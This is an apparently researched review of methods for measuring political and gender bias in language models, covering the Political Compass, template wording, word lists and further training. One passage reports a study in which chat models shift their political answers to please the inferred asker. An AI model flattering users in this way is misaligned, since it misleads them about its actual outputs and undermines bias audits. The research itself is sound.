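The totals are 0.32 for agreement and 0.13 for disagreement. The gap is 0.19, so the answer is "agree". However, the paper's appendix describes a slightly different rule, in which the researchers normalise the totals before applying the threshold. If that means dividing each total by their sum of 0.45, the totals become 0.71 and 0.29, the gap grows to 0.42, and the answer changes to "strongly agree". Anyone repeating the study would need to check the published code to see which rule produced the scores.

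### What the scores showed

Feng and colleagues tested 14 language models, from BERT and RoBERTa to GPT-4, and found at least one in each quarter of the political compass. BERT and its variants were generally more conservative on the social axis than the GPT models. The models' average distance from the centre was 2.97 on the social axis and 0.87 on the economic axis.

They then continued the training of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six bodies of text: left, centre and right-leaning news, and the same three categories from the discussion site Reddit. Left-leaning text generally moved the scores to the left and right-leaning text to the right. The most striking change came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other changes were fairly small. These are the average changes for RoBERTa:

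| Further training on | Social axis | Economic axis |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Social media | 1.60 | 0.61 |

These numbers are hard to judge because the website doesn't publish its scoring formula. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out the formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a model to the results. They found that 18 statements affect only the economic score, 43 only the social score, and one neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47.

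By this measure, the average economic change after training on news (0.90) is smaller than the effect of moving the answer to one statement from one end of the scale to the other. The average social change after training on social media (1.60) corresponds to three or four of the 43 statements. The change of 6.00 after training on left-leaning Reddit text corresponds to about 13 statements, far too many for a few unstable answers to explain.

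Feng and colleagues also divided their text at 20 January 2017, when Donald Trump first took office. Most of the models trained on the later text were further from the centre than those trained on the earlier text, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of growing polarisation. But training RoBERTa for longer and on more partisan text did not move its scores towards the extremes of the compass.

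### Hate speech and misinformation

To find out whether partisan training affects practical tasks, the team trained five versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. One was the original model, and the other four had first been trained further on left- or right-leaning news or Reddit text. Overall accuracy hardly differed on one hate speech dataset, ranging from 88.3% to 88.8%. On misinformation, the original model reached 88.8% and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit text reached 86.0%.

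The differences were clearer for particular targets. Both left-trained versions did better than both right-trained versions on hate speech against Black people, and the reverse was true for hate speech against white people, though the gaps were at most two percentage points. The pattern was not consistent, since the two right-trained versions had the best and the worst scores on hate speech against men. Both left- and right-trained versions were also stricter about misinformation from outlets of the opposite leaning.

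These comparisons depend only on which text each version was trained on, not on its position on the compass. They are therefore reasonable evidence that partisan text affects later classifiers, even if the questionnaire doesn't measure ideology.

### A general preference for "agree"

Of the 46 words on the two lists, only "agree", "agreed", "disagree" and "disagreed" fit naturally between "I" and "with this statement". "I support with this statement", for example, is ungrammatical. The score therefore depends almost entirely on two of the twelve verbs. The unequal length of the lists probably matters little, because the two missing forms, "disagrees" and "reject", would not fit the blank either.

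A model may also give "agree" a higher probability than "disagree" in this sentence regardless of the statement, just as BERT tends to give "he" a higher probability than "she" regardless of the profession. This would not skew the score on an axis if agreement counted equally often towards each end. According to Debevc and colleagues, agreement counts towards the right on nine economic statements and towards the left on nine, but on the social axis the split is 31 to 12. Judging by the wording, agreement is the conservative answer on the 31, which include statements in favour of the death penalty and against abortion.

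Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always gives the same extreme answer would score about 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis and zero on the economic axis. RoBERTa's original social score of 2.97 is well within that range, so a general preference for "agree" could have produced it. The swing to −3.03 could have happened because left-leaning Reddit users often write "I disagree", whatever the topic, or because RoBERTa picked up their views on abortion and policing. We can't separate these explanations using the social score alone.

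The averages for all 14 models could likewise reflect either political content or a habit of giving the same answer. Scores were further from the centre on the social axis than on the economic axis, and Feng and colleagues suggest this is because people discuss social issues more than economic ones online. A habit of giving the same answer would produce this pattern too. The models' answers are unlikely to be pure noise, because random answering would spread scores more widely on the economic axis (a standard deviation of about 2.0, by Debevc and colleagues' formula) than on the social axis (about 1.2).

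An experiment with generative models shows how strongly agreement alone can affect the score. Debevc and colleagues used one prompt that told the models to accept the premise of each statement. This moved the social score in the authoritarian direction for all 12 model variants they tested in chat, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. The economic score changed by at most 0.81 points. Agreement with "Astrology accurately explains many things" rose by 1.2 steps on the four-point scale, which suggests that the models had become more compliant rather than more conservative. The size of the effect may differ for masked models, but the imbalance in the statements affects any model that takes the test.

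The economic results are better evidence that RoBERTa absorbed political views, because a constant preference for "agree" largely cancels out on that axis. If left-leaning text consistently moved the economic score left and right-leaning text moved it right, that preference would be a poor explanation. But the average economic changes are so small that one or two statements could account for them.

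### Checking for the preference

A simple check is to remove the statement and keep the rest of the template, as in "Please respond to the following statement: I [blank] with this statement." Suppose the model in the invented example then gives the agree words a total of 0.40 and the disagree words 0.10, a ratio of 4 to 1, compared with about 2.5 to 1 when the statement about spanking was included. The statement has made agreement less likely relative to disagreement, but the answer still counts as "agree".

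Kurita and colleagues used the same correction for the prior for gender. Feng and colleagues don't describe such a baseline in their method, so their scores combine the effect of the statements with any preference the template creates.

Reversing each statement would be a stronger check, because a template with no statement in it is odd text. If a model prefers "agree" both after "Good parents sometimes have to spank their children" and after "It is always wrong for parents to spank their children", its answers are not evidence of a view on spanking. The reversed statement should avoid "not", which masked models often handle badly. The same problem may affect the original test, since 18 of the 62 statements contain "no", "not", "never" or a form such as "shouldn't". A model that largely ignores the "not" in "Possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a criminal offence" would be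 responding to the opposite opinion.

Under Feng and colleagues' threshold rule, a tiny change in probability can turn "agree" into "disagree" when the totals are close. Researchers could also replace the threshold with an expected score, which weights each possible answer by its probability, so that small changes in probability have small effects. Debevc and colleagues did this with generative models, but a masked model supplies the probabilities just as easily.

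### Are BERT models really more conservative than GPT models?

Feng and colleagues scored generative models differently from masked models, which complicates their comparison of BERT and GPT. They asked each generative model to respond to the statement, repeated this with ten random seeds, and used a stance detector to classify whether each response agreed or disagreed with the statement. They discarded responses when the detector was not confident.

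Three annotators checked 110 of the generated responses. Thirty responses took no clear stance, and the detector was right on 97% of the other 80. A generative model can avoid the question, and the procedure discards many of its evasive answers. A masked model can't avoid it in the same way, because even a slight preference for "agree" over "disagree" becomes an answer. If filling in a blank produces "agree" more often than free writing does, masked models will look more conservative on the social axis even if they learned the same associations as generative models.

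Feng and colleagues propose that BERT scored as more conservative than GPT models because it learned from books, which tend to be more conservative than the modern web pages used to train GPT models. They also propose that human feedback moved the later GPT models further from BERT. Both could have contributed, but most of BERT's training text came from Wikipedia. To check whether the difference comes from the models or from how they were tested, a researcher could give GPT-2 the same template up to the word "I" and compare the probabilities of "agree" and "disagree" as the next word. If GPT-2 scored about as conservatively as BERT, the testing procedure would be the more likely explanation.

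The later study *Why the Unexpected?* (Barkhordar, Thapa and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem. It used a Persian translation of the template with five masked models and had four generative models write responses. Four of the masked models had social scores between 1.03 and 2.56, and the fifth, a multilingual BERT, scored −0.05. All four generative models were on the libertarian side, between −0.56 and −3.28. The study found the same contrast between masked and generative models as Feng and colleagues but, like them, tested the two kinds of model with different procedures.

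The Persian scores give another reason for doubt. XLM-RoBERTa and ParsBERT both scored 2.56 on the social axis, and ParsBigBird and ParsRoBERTa both scored 1.03. With 43 statements contributing to the score, two exact matches among five models would be surprising if each model responded to the content in its own way. The models in each pair may have given nearly the same answer to most social statements. Answers to individual statements would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only the total scores.

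### How stable were the answers?

Feng and colleagues tested whether rewording changed the results and concluded that the models' answers were moderately stable. They paraphrased the statements with six tools and tried seven prompts, including "What do you think about the following statement" and "Do you agree or disagree with the following statement". All seven prompts ask for a written response rather than a word to fill a blank, so none tests an alternative to "I [blank] with this statement", the wording on which every English masked-model score depends. Masked probes outside questionnaires are often sensitive to wording, so there is little reason to assume that this one isn't.

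A useful alternative would be to use the prompt "My view of this statement is [blank]" and compare "positive" with "negative". If RoBERTa still moved from one side of the social axis to the other after training on left-leaning Reddit text, the result would no longer depend on how often people write "agree".

### Criticism of the Political Compass

Feng and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses of the test. It focuses on Western debates, its scoring is unclear, and critics have accused it of vague statements and a libertarian bias. Its two scores also can't show that someone is liberal on one issue and conservative on another. They say their method works with any questionnaire, and they report similar findings with another, 8 Values. They also defend the use of a blank by noting that many earlier studies used one, including Petroni and colleagues' work on factual knowledge.

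The reply addresses objections to the statements but not the possibility that the model tends to predict "agree" regardless of the statement, which would affect any questionnaire that uses the same template. The comparison with factual probes is also weak, because there are no correct answers against which to check RoBERTa's responses about taxes.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, add that the test's creators have published little about how they developed the statements or tested them on people. Some statements, such as the one about astrology, have no obvious connection to politics, and others push respondents towards an answer. Debevc and colleagues note that the test dates from 2001 and appears to have changed little since. They also see no reason to treat its centre as the average opinion of any public today, so a score of 2.97 does not mean that a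 model is more conservative than most people.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using the test by citing Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on different political tests. This is a fair argument for using the test to measure the general direction of a generative model's answers. It is less persuasive for masked models, since the tests could give similar results simply because they share a template.

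### A questionnaire that cancels out agreement

Faulborn and colleagues designed a measure that avoids the problem. They took political items from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and labelled each statement as left or right. For each side, they subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree:

support for a side = share agreeing − share disagreeing

overall score = (support for the right − support for the left) / 2

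The overall score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with every statement gets a support of 1 for both sides, so its score is (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. On the social axis of the Political Compass, the same model would look strongly conservative.

They presented each statement in 30 ways, combining ten introductions with three versions of the statement: the original, a paraphrase, and one expressing the opposite political view. With 11 generative models, 89 statements from the two questionnaires and three runs each, this produced 88,110 answers. No model was clearly on the right. Models trained to follow instructions leaned left, while those without such training averaged close to zero.

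The two questionnaires ranked the models similarly but not identically. Kendall's tau was 0.60 for cultural issues and 0.71 for economic ones, so they put roughly 44 and 47 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The Political Compass also made GPT-3.5 look more biased than the survey did. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse work should not expect support from society, and also that the government should do more to provide for everyone. Faulborn and colleagues attribute these answers to the framing of the statements, but a tendency to agree with whatever is stated would explain them equally well.

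None of their models was masked, so the most relevant results are for models without instruction training, which BERT and RoBERTa also lack. One such model, the smaller Llama 2, scored moderately left-wing when prompted with "Give your opinion on the provided statement" but strongly right-wing with "Please respond to the provided statement". The second wording nearly matches the opening of Feng and colleagues' template. A single template is therefore a poor basis for placing RoBERTa on the left or right, although these results don't prove that it would be equally unstable.

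Faulborn and colleagues also found that the stance detector from the 2023 study performed poorly on their data. After they trained it on 1,320 labelled answers, its F1 score roughly doubled to 0.93. Their task was harder because the detector also had to recognise neutral and irrelevant answers. The problem affects only the scores of generative models, but the comparison between BERT and GPT relies on those scores.

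### Neutral training text and repeated testing

The change in RoBERTa's scores is stronger evidence than its original position, because both versions completed the same template. But a change after training on political text may not come from the text's political content. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, trained four generative models on eight datasets, half political and half neutral. They compared the models' scores before and after training for four kinds of task, such as classification and summarisation.

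Across both axes, training on neutral text changed the scores significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons, and training on political text did so in 24. A significant change is therefore not enough to prove that a model has absorbed political views, although these counts don't show whether political text caused larger changes or moved the scores in a more consistent direction. Kamal and colleagues also found that the wording of the prompt strongly affected many scores, while the settings that control how a model generates text had little effect.

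Their numbers apply to generative models trained to follow instructions, but a neutral comparison is just as necessary for RoBERTa. Feng and colleagues had suitable text for one, since their centre category for Reddit consisted of communities that don't discuss politics. If that text moved the social score almost as much as the left-leaning text did, most of the change would have nothing to do with politics. The average changes they report for news and social media don't show whether this happened, because they combine left, centre and right.

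Debevc and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure how much the test procedure affects scores. They tested eight generative models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 300 configurations, varying the language, the instructions, the order of the answers and other features. They concluded that a single pass through the test does not reliably estimate a model's position. Changing the language alone often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, about as much as the average changes in RoBERTa after training on news.

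Most of the larger models still leaned towards the libertarian left on average, so the test detected a consistent pattern in their answers. The smallest Gemma model scored close to the centre, but its individual answers pointed left or right no more consistently than chance. A score near zero can therefore mean that a model is not responding to the statements at all. This also applies to masked models, especially small ones like BERT.

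### Whose opinion is in the blank?

A model's answer can also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six generative models the Political Compass and other political questions. All six leaned left at first. When the question began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", five of the six moved to the right of centre on the Political Compass. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less. When the researchers asked which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the one favoured by Democrats 75% of the time.

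Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the shift to models adapting to their users, a tendency that training on human feedback probably reinforces. BERT and RoBERTa have had no such training, so the finding doesn't transfer to them directly. But a related problem is that nothing in masked training links the "I" in Feng and colleagues' template to the model, so the prediction is better understood as an estimate of what the writer of such a passage would say. If the passage began "As a lifelong conservative", a good masked model should change its prediction, because those words give information about the writer.

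## How much does the result change when the sentence is reworded?

If a masked model's prediction estimates what the writer of a passage would say, rewording the passage can change the prediction even when the underlying question stays the same. Early researchers gave this little attention and, according to *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), relied on a single prompt, written by hand and chosen by intuition. The election studies and the Political Compass study likewise used only one or two sentences for most of their questions. Most tests of rewording concern gender rather than politics, but their results are bad enough that one template is not sufficient support for a claim about a party.

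### One model, five wordings

Seshadri and colleagues ran the most direct test on a masked model. They gave RoBERTa-base the template "[target] is [attribute]", with male or female words as targets and positive or negative traits as attributes. Using Kurita and colleagues' prior-corrected score, they counted the traits that the model linked more strongly with men. They then replaced "is" with "was", "tends to be", "is prone to being" and "can be described as", and repeated the count. A small group of language-processing experts had reviewed these rewordings beforehand.

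| Wording | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| [target] is [attribute] | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| [target] was [attribute] | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| [target] can be described as [attribute] | 6.09% | 2.74% |
| Average of the four rewordings | 52.50% | 55.27% |

Changing "is" to "was" in the sentence reverses the conclusion that RoBERTa links most traits with women. The standard deviation across rewordings is about 35 percentage points, so their average of close to 50% is not evidence of balance.

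In each row, the figures for positive and negative traits are within five points of each other, so the wording seems to shift all the traits together. The correction for the prior may be responsible. Within one template, it subtracts the same quantity from every trait's score, so an error in that quantity moves every score by the same amount. Counting the traits above zero then exaggerates the shift. If the scores followed a bell curve, moving them all by 1.2 standard deviations would raise the share above zero from 22% to 67%.

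Subtracting the negative percentage from the positive one removes most of this common shift. The differences are 0.6 points for "is", −4.4 for "was" and 3.4 for "can be described as". They vary much less than the raw percentages, but they are small and change sign, so they don't show that RoBERTa describes either gender more favourably.

The rewordings are not perfect paraphrases. "Is prone to being" usually introduces a fault, so it fits positive traits badly, and "was" may suggest that the person is dead. Some of the variation may therefore properly reflect changes in meaning. This explanation is weaker for "can be described as", which means nearly the same as "is" and produced the lowest figures in the table.

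These numbers come from a test of gender in one fairly small model, so we can't use them to estimate how far a party's score would move. But the calculation isn't specific to gender. "Democrats" and "Republicans" also differ in how well they fit a given sentence, and that difference could change with the tense, for instance if news reports use the past tense more often for a party that has just lost power.

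### Why small edits matter

Grammar is the simplest reason that rewording changes the result. "Corrupt" fits in "The senator is a [blank] politician" but "honest" does not, and changing "a" to "an" reverses this. Punctuation can also matter, because the model may assign much of the probability to a full stop if the template ends at the blank without one.

Short sentences also give a model little context. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun, 2022) compared 17 short templates, such as "The metalsmith said that", with longer sentences adapted from Wikipedia. It measured the gap between the probabilities that GPT-2 gave to "he" and "she" as the next word. For the small GPT-2, the average gap was 0.164 with the templates and 0.060 with the Wikipedia sentences. When "person" replaced the profession in the templates, the gap was still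 0.126, so about three quarters of the original gap did not depend on the profession.

Their results for individual templates also show that the choice of score can make wording look more important than it is. These are averages calculated from their figures:

| Templates ending in | P(he) − P(she) | P(he) / P(she) |
|---|---|---|
| "that" (6 templates) | 0.064 | 2.3 |
| "because" (11 templates) | 0.167 | 2.5 |

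The bias is more than twice as large after "because" when measured as the difference between the two pronoun probabilities, but almost the same when measured as their ratio. Pronouns of both genders are more likely after "because", which increases the difference but not the ratio. A log-ratio avoids this problem but doesn't remove every effect of wording. The ratios for single templates still ranged from 1.5 ("The [profession] cried because") to 4.0 ("The [profession] drove because").

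The model splits probability among synonyms such as "corrupt", "crooked" and "dishonest", so a rewording that makes "crooked" more likely can lower the score for "corrupt" even when the completions are no less negative overall. Adding up the synonyms' probabilities helps, as it did in Chu and colleagues' comparison with opinion surveys.

Some researchers have tried to avoid these effects with sentences that have almost no meaning, such as "This is the [blank]". Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, tested whether such templates are interchangeable. They scored random sets of professions for gender bias with each template and correlated the results. Many correlations were weak and some were negative. "There is the [blank]" and "The [blank] is there" contain the same words, yet their scores were slightly negatively correlated. This test used the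 model's internal representation of the whole sentence rather than its predictions for a blank. The templates agreed better when the researchers used only the target word's representation.

A second test did use predictions. Delobelle and colleagues measured how far each template's probabilities were from those for "This is the [blank]", using relative entropy:

distance = Σ P(w | template) × log ( P(w | template) / P(w | "This is the [blank]") )

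The distance is zero if the two sentences give every word the same probability. Changing "This" to "That" produced a distance of 0.70, so the words predicted after "That is the" were, on a geometric average, about twice as probable as after "This is the". On gendered words alone the distance was only 0.05. It rose to 0.83 for the template with two blanks, "The [blank] is a [blank]", which Kurita and colleagues used. Similar sentences may therefore be nearly interchangeable for the words that matter in a study, but researchers have to check this for their own words.

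The team also compared whole bias measures across five language models, and again some agreed closely while others did not. Five models are too few to estimate precisely how well any two measures agree, but the result is a reason not to treat the measures as interchangeable.

### Templates with favourite answers

Some templates largely determine the prediction, whatever name a researcher inserts. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, using the larger BERT and factual sentences like those Petroni and colleagues had used. They hid the subject as well as the answer, as in "[blank] was born in [blank]", and compared the model's predictions for the last blank with those it made when it could see the names. The two sets of predictions had a correlation above 0.6 in more than half of the 41 relations they tested.

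Cao and colleagues also built a set of facts in which each possible answer to a question occurred equally often. The five most common correct answers covered only 8% of cases on average, but BERT's five most common predictions still covered 52%. BERT was correct on 16.5% of these facts, compared with 30.4% of the original ones. They describe this as guided guessing, in which the template supplies a set of favoured answers and the subject has a moderate influence on the choice.

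In their most striking example, the model had to name the place where a person had worked. It was right 11.0% of the time with "[person] used to work in [blank]" and 40.3% of the time with "[person] was born in [blank]". The second sentence is about birthplace, but the answers the model tends to give for it happen to resemble the correct workplaces. A political researcher who keeps whichever template agrees best with an outside ranking could likewise choose one that is about the wrong thing. Guo and colleagues ran this risk.

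A sentence's other words also affect how the model completes it, so the completions for a party mean little until a researcher has compared them with those for the same sentence with the party's name hidden.

### The choice of words to score

Even with a perfect template, the result depends on the word list used to represent a quality such as honesty or hostility. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier work. One list of unpleasant words included "divorce", "jail", "poverty" and "cancer", and a list for domestic work included "mom", which would build a link between domestic work and women into the measurement.

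Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters by using six published lists of words for women to measure whether reviews of romance novels or reviews of history and biography books portray women in more unpleasant terms. They found a large difference between the genres with some lists and no clear difference with others. They used an older kind of model that gives each word a single fixed representation, but they expected the problem to extend to models like BERT.

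In political text, a word that seems negative may just reflect the topic. If one party talks more about health care, its model will probably predict "cancer" more often, and a list that counts "cancer" as unpleasant will make that interest look like hostility. Antoniak and Mimno advise researchers to publish every list with the reasons for it and to repeat the analysis with other lists for the same concept. A study that combines four templates with three lists should report all twelve results.

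### Do larger or newer models solve the problem?

Larger models do not seem to be less sensitive to prompt wording. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, tested 12 generative models with nine prompt formats that differed only in the instructions and the lettering of the answers. Each model's result on one bias score, which runs from −100 to 100, varied by 13 to 34 points across the formats, with no clear pattern by model size or instruction training. Adding four worked examples to the prompt narrowed the range on this score for most models, but not all.

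Wording still affects the answers of more recent models, though the direction of their bias is often stable. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight generative models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, wording each question in five equivalent ways. The answer changed at least once for 17.1% of model-statement pairs. Part of this variation is random, since in a matched comparison the answer changed in 10.5% of cases across three different wordings and in 6.3% across three identical requests. Each model's overall score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the wordings, but the models' ranking mostly stayed the same.

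*BanglaBBQ* (2026) tested three models on stereotypes in Bangladesh, using three wordings. Every bias score was positive under all three, but in Bangla one model went from least to most biased when the wording changed. A change of software may have contributed. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an audit that included politicians, asking for numerical instead of verbal labels was associated with larger measured bias.

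Rewording a question can also make newer models refuse to answer. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to rate places on qualities such as the intelligence of their inhabitants. Reversing the rating scale raised refusals on the intelligence question from 10% to 61%. Masked models cannot refuse, so their results do not vary for this reason.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found much larger effects in six open models. Mentioning gender in a prompt, or phrasing the prompt as an instruction, shifted about half of the probability between "he", "she" and "they" on average. Asking for a "gendered pronoun" changes a prompt more than a paraphrase does, because it adds information. The political equivalent would be to add "Republican or Democratic" to a sentence that had not mentioned parties.

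Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) provide the main counterevidence in *Flaw or Artifact?*, arguing that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. When they scored Gemma 2 on a set of science questions by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across 12 prompts. Its accuracy hardly varied when another language model judged whether each written answer was correct. This change in scoring also made the prompts rank four open models more consistently, raising the average rank correlation between prompts from 0.30 to 0.92.

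This is reassuring for generative models but not for masked probes, which rely on the kind of probability scoring that Hua and colleagues found unstable. Their solution also requires a correct answer for the judge to check responses against, which political probes lack. Judges can themselves be sensitive to wording. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions changed its majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

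These studies from 2024 to 2026 all tested generative models. A newer masked model such as ModernBERT may be less sensitive to rewording than RoBERTa-base, but researchers would have to repeat Seshadri and colleagues' test on it before relying on that.

### More templates, from real text

The obvious remedy is to use many templates taken from real text, as Card and colleagues did when they hid mentions of immigrants in speeches. For *CALM*, Gupta, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2023) drew 224 templates from 16 existing datasets for tasks such as question answering. When they reworded the templates, the bias scores of five generative models changed by less than 10%. Earlier researchers had seen changes of about 70% or more on two older tests built from a narrow range of sentences.

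Individual templates in *CALM* still gave very different results, and only their average was steady. That average can also be consistently wrong. Gupta and colleagues' score uses the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups in each template. Because this gap can't be negative, chance differences add to it instead of cancelling out, so the score would be above zero even for a model that treated every group alike.

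Using more templates makes an audit more accurate, even when the number of responses stays the same. Gan and colleagues compared audits of 200 responses with the average over 360 templates. An audit that used one template for all 200 statements differed from that average by 10.63 percentage points, while one that drew its 200 responses at random from all the templates and statements differed by 1.86. Their templates also varied the role, the tone and the task, so rewording alone would probably cause smaller errors.

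Using real sentences is difficult because they may become false when a researcher swaps one party for another. Elbouanani and colleagues screened out such sentences, but this requires judgement, so it is best done before anyone has seen the scores. Fixing the templates in advance prevents researchers from keeping only the wordings that worked, though the templates may still be poor.

A baseline with an empty or neutral target helps with claims about a single party, but it cancels out when a researcher compares how likely one word is for two parties in the same template, just as the base model's probability cancels out in a comparison of two newspapers. The score that Seshadri and colleagues tested included a baseline and still changed with the wording. Neutral targets are hard to find. "Person" still favoured "he" in GPT-2, and "party" in "The party is [blank]" could mean a celebration.

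### An invented comparison of two parties

Suppose a researcher compares two parties using five templates. The score is the log-ratio of the probability of "honest" to that of "corrupt", so a positive score means "honest" is more likely. The numbers are invented.

| Template | Party A | Party B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [party] politicians are [blank]. | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| [party] politicians were [blank]. | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
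| Most [party] politicians are [blank]. | −0.6 | −1.3 | 0.7 |
| [party] politicians can be described as [blank]. | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| People say that [party] politicians are [blank]. | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The average gap favours Party A by 0.3, but the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.63. Some wordings favour one party and some the other. This variation doesn't come from sentences that favour "honest" for everybody, because comparing the parties within each template removes that effect.

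To generalise beyond these five sentences, the researcher has to treat the template as a random factor, meaning a sample from the many wordings that would have worked equally well. The standard error of the average gap is then 0.63 / √5, or 0.28, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.1. Party A scored higher in three of the five sentences, and by 0.3 on average across all five, but because the interval includes zero, the data do not support the claim that the model generally links Party A more closely with honesty. If the average and the spread stayed the same, the researcher would need about 20 templates for the interval to exclude zero.

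Adding politicians' names instead of templates would not solve this. With T templates and N names in each, the uncertainty has two parts:

variance of the average gap = (variance between templates) / T + (remaining variance) / (T × N)

Adding names reduces the uncertainty due to the choice of names, but not the uncertainty due to the choice of templates. A study with five templates and 1,000 names has 5,000 scores. An ordinary significance test that treats these scores as independent could give a very small p-value for a gap that would disappear with five other templates.

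The calculation assumes that the templates are a fair sample of some larger set. Gan and colleagues apply the same idea from generalizability theory, a method for working out how far a test score depends on the particular questions and conditions. They state which set of conditions their results cover. Five sentences written by one person are not a random sample, and five near-copies of one sentence provide less information than five distinct sentences. Templates drawn at random from real sentences about politicians come closer to meeting the assumption, and the result then applies to sentences of that kind.

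## Does the association come from the political text or from the model's earlier training?

A score that stays the same under every rewording can still reflect text the researcher didn't mean to study. When a researcher continues BERT's training on a newspaper, its predictions depend both on the newspaper and on the books and Wikipedia articles that Google first trained it on. The further training adjusts the base model wherever its predictions don't match the newspaper. If the newspaper rarely mentions a politician, few of those adjustments concern that politician, so the predictions about them stay close to the base model's.

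Two newspapers' models that share a base inherit the same associations, but they can still differ when the newspapers don't, because training can move them different distances from the base. In a hypothetical example, the base model gives "corrupt" a probability of 0.02 in "The senator is [blank]", and both newspapers use "corrupt" in 10% of such sentences. Newspaper A writes about senators constantly, so its model covers 90% of the distance from 0.02 to 0.10. Newspaper B seldom does, so its model covers 30%. The models then give "corrupt" probabilities of 0.092 and 0.044, although both newspapers use it at the same rate.

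Model A: 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.092

Model B: 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.044

Model A's probability is about twice model B's, although the newspapers describe senators exactly the same way. Normalising by the base model's probability of 0.02 doesn't help, since it cancels out when the two models are compared.

### How much earlier knowledge survives

Palakodety and colleagues measured how much factual knowledge BERT kept after they trained it on Indian YouTube comments. They reused the factual sentences that Petroni and colleagues collected and counted how often each model's top completion was correct.

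| Type of fact | Number of facts | BERT as released | Trained on national channels | Trained on all channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 2,937 | 40.17% | 37.79% | 37.01% |
| Place of death | 1,825 | 24.57% | 19.88% | 18.40% |
| Year of birth | 765 | 3.34% | 2.90% | 2.36% |
| Common-sense facts | 11,458 | 12.71% | 10.55% | 10.85% |

Accuracy on birthplaces fell by only about three percentage points, so most of that knowledge survived. One reason is that the team trained on only 20,000 batches of 16 sequences, whereas the original BERT was trained on a million batches of 256, or 800 times as many sequences. The comments also contained little about where people were born, so nothing in them contradicted what BERT had already learned. Birthplaces therefore test what happens when the new text contains little or nothing about a subject, as with a minor politician in a national newspaper.

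The errors in birth years were more revealing. The further-trained models often predicted 1947, the year of India's independence, whoever the person was. BERT could predict very few birth years correctly before the further training, so the models defaulted to a year that was prominent in the comments. The same could happen with adjectives. If a newspaper uses "embattled" constantly, a model further trained on its text may predict the word for a politician the newspaper has never called embattled, because the base model had no strong prediction for that politician.

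### When a famous name outweighs the article

Field and Tsvetkov (2019), in *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis*, tested how far BERT's earlier training affects how it represents people in the news. They used BERT as released to compute a vector for each mention of a person's name in its sentence. A second model, which they had trained on words that people had rated for power, converted each vector into a power score. They then repeated the procedure with the name hidden, so that the score had to come from the rest of the sentence.

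They tried two tasks. The first was to rank the 20 people whom *Forbes* listed as the world's most powerful in 2016, using American news from that year. The second was to reproduce human judgements of which of two people an article portrayed as more powerful, using articles about allegations of sexual harassment against the comedian Aziz Ansari.

| Task | Name visible | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
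| *Forbes* list (rank correlation) | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Ansari articles (share of 383 pairs in the right order) | 41.8% | 49.6% |

Showing the model the name improved the result on the *Forbes* list, where a person's usual reputation is a good guide, though with 20 people neither correlation was statistically significant. It worsened the result on the Ansari articles, to below what guessing would achieve. A second way of computing the scores gave the same pattern, with 49.3% for visible names and 59.0% for hidden ones. Field and Tsvetkov argue that the #MeToo movement reversed the usual roles, and that BERT's original training text had presented the men involved as powerful. They did not check that text, but the improvement from hiding the names supports their explanation.

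Hiding the name also discards useful information. On ordinary words, it lowered the correlation between predicted and human power ratings from 0.79 to 0.64. Field and Tsvetkov's earlier method, from *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019), uses the verbs instead of the name. It raises the power score of the person who performs an action such as "dismissed" and lowers the score of the person who undergoes it. On a smaller set of 49 pairs, it was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 42.9% for BERT with visible names. Further training on the articles might have narrowed this gap, but Field and Tsvetkov did not try it, and a few hundred articles about one scandal would be very little text next to all of Wikipedia.

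### Tracing newer models to their training text

Researchers can now inspect the training text of some generative models directly. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training sets of three model families and classified whether each supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state. They then asked the models about the same policies. Across the eight policies, the balance of opinion in the documents had an average correlation of 0.88 with the models' answers.

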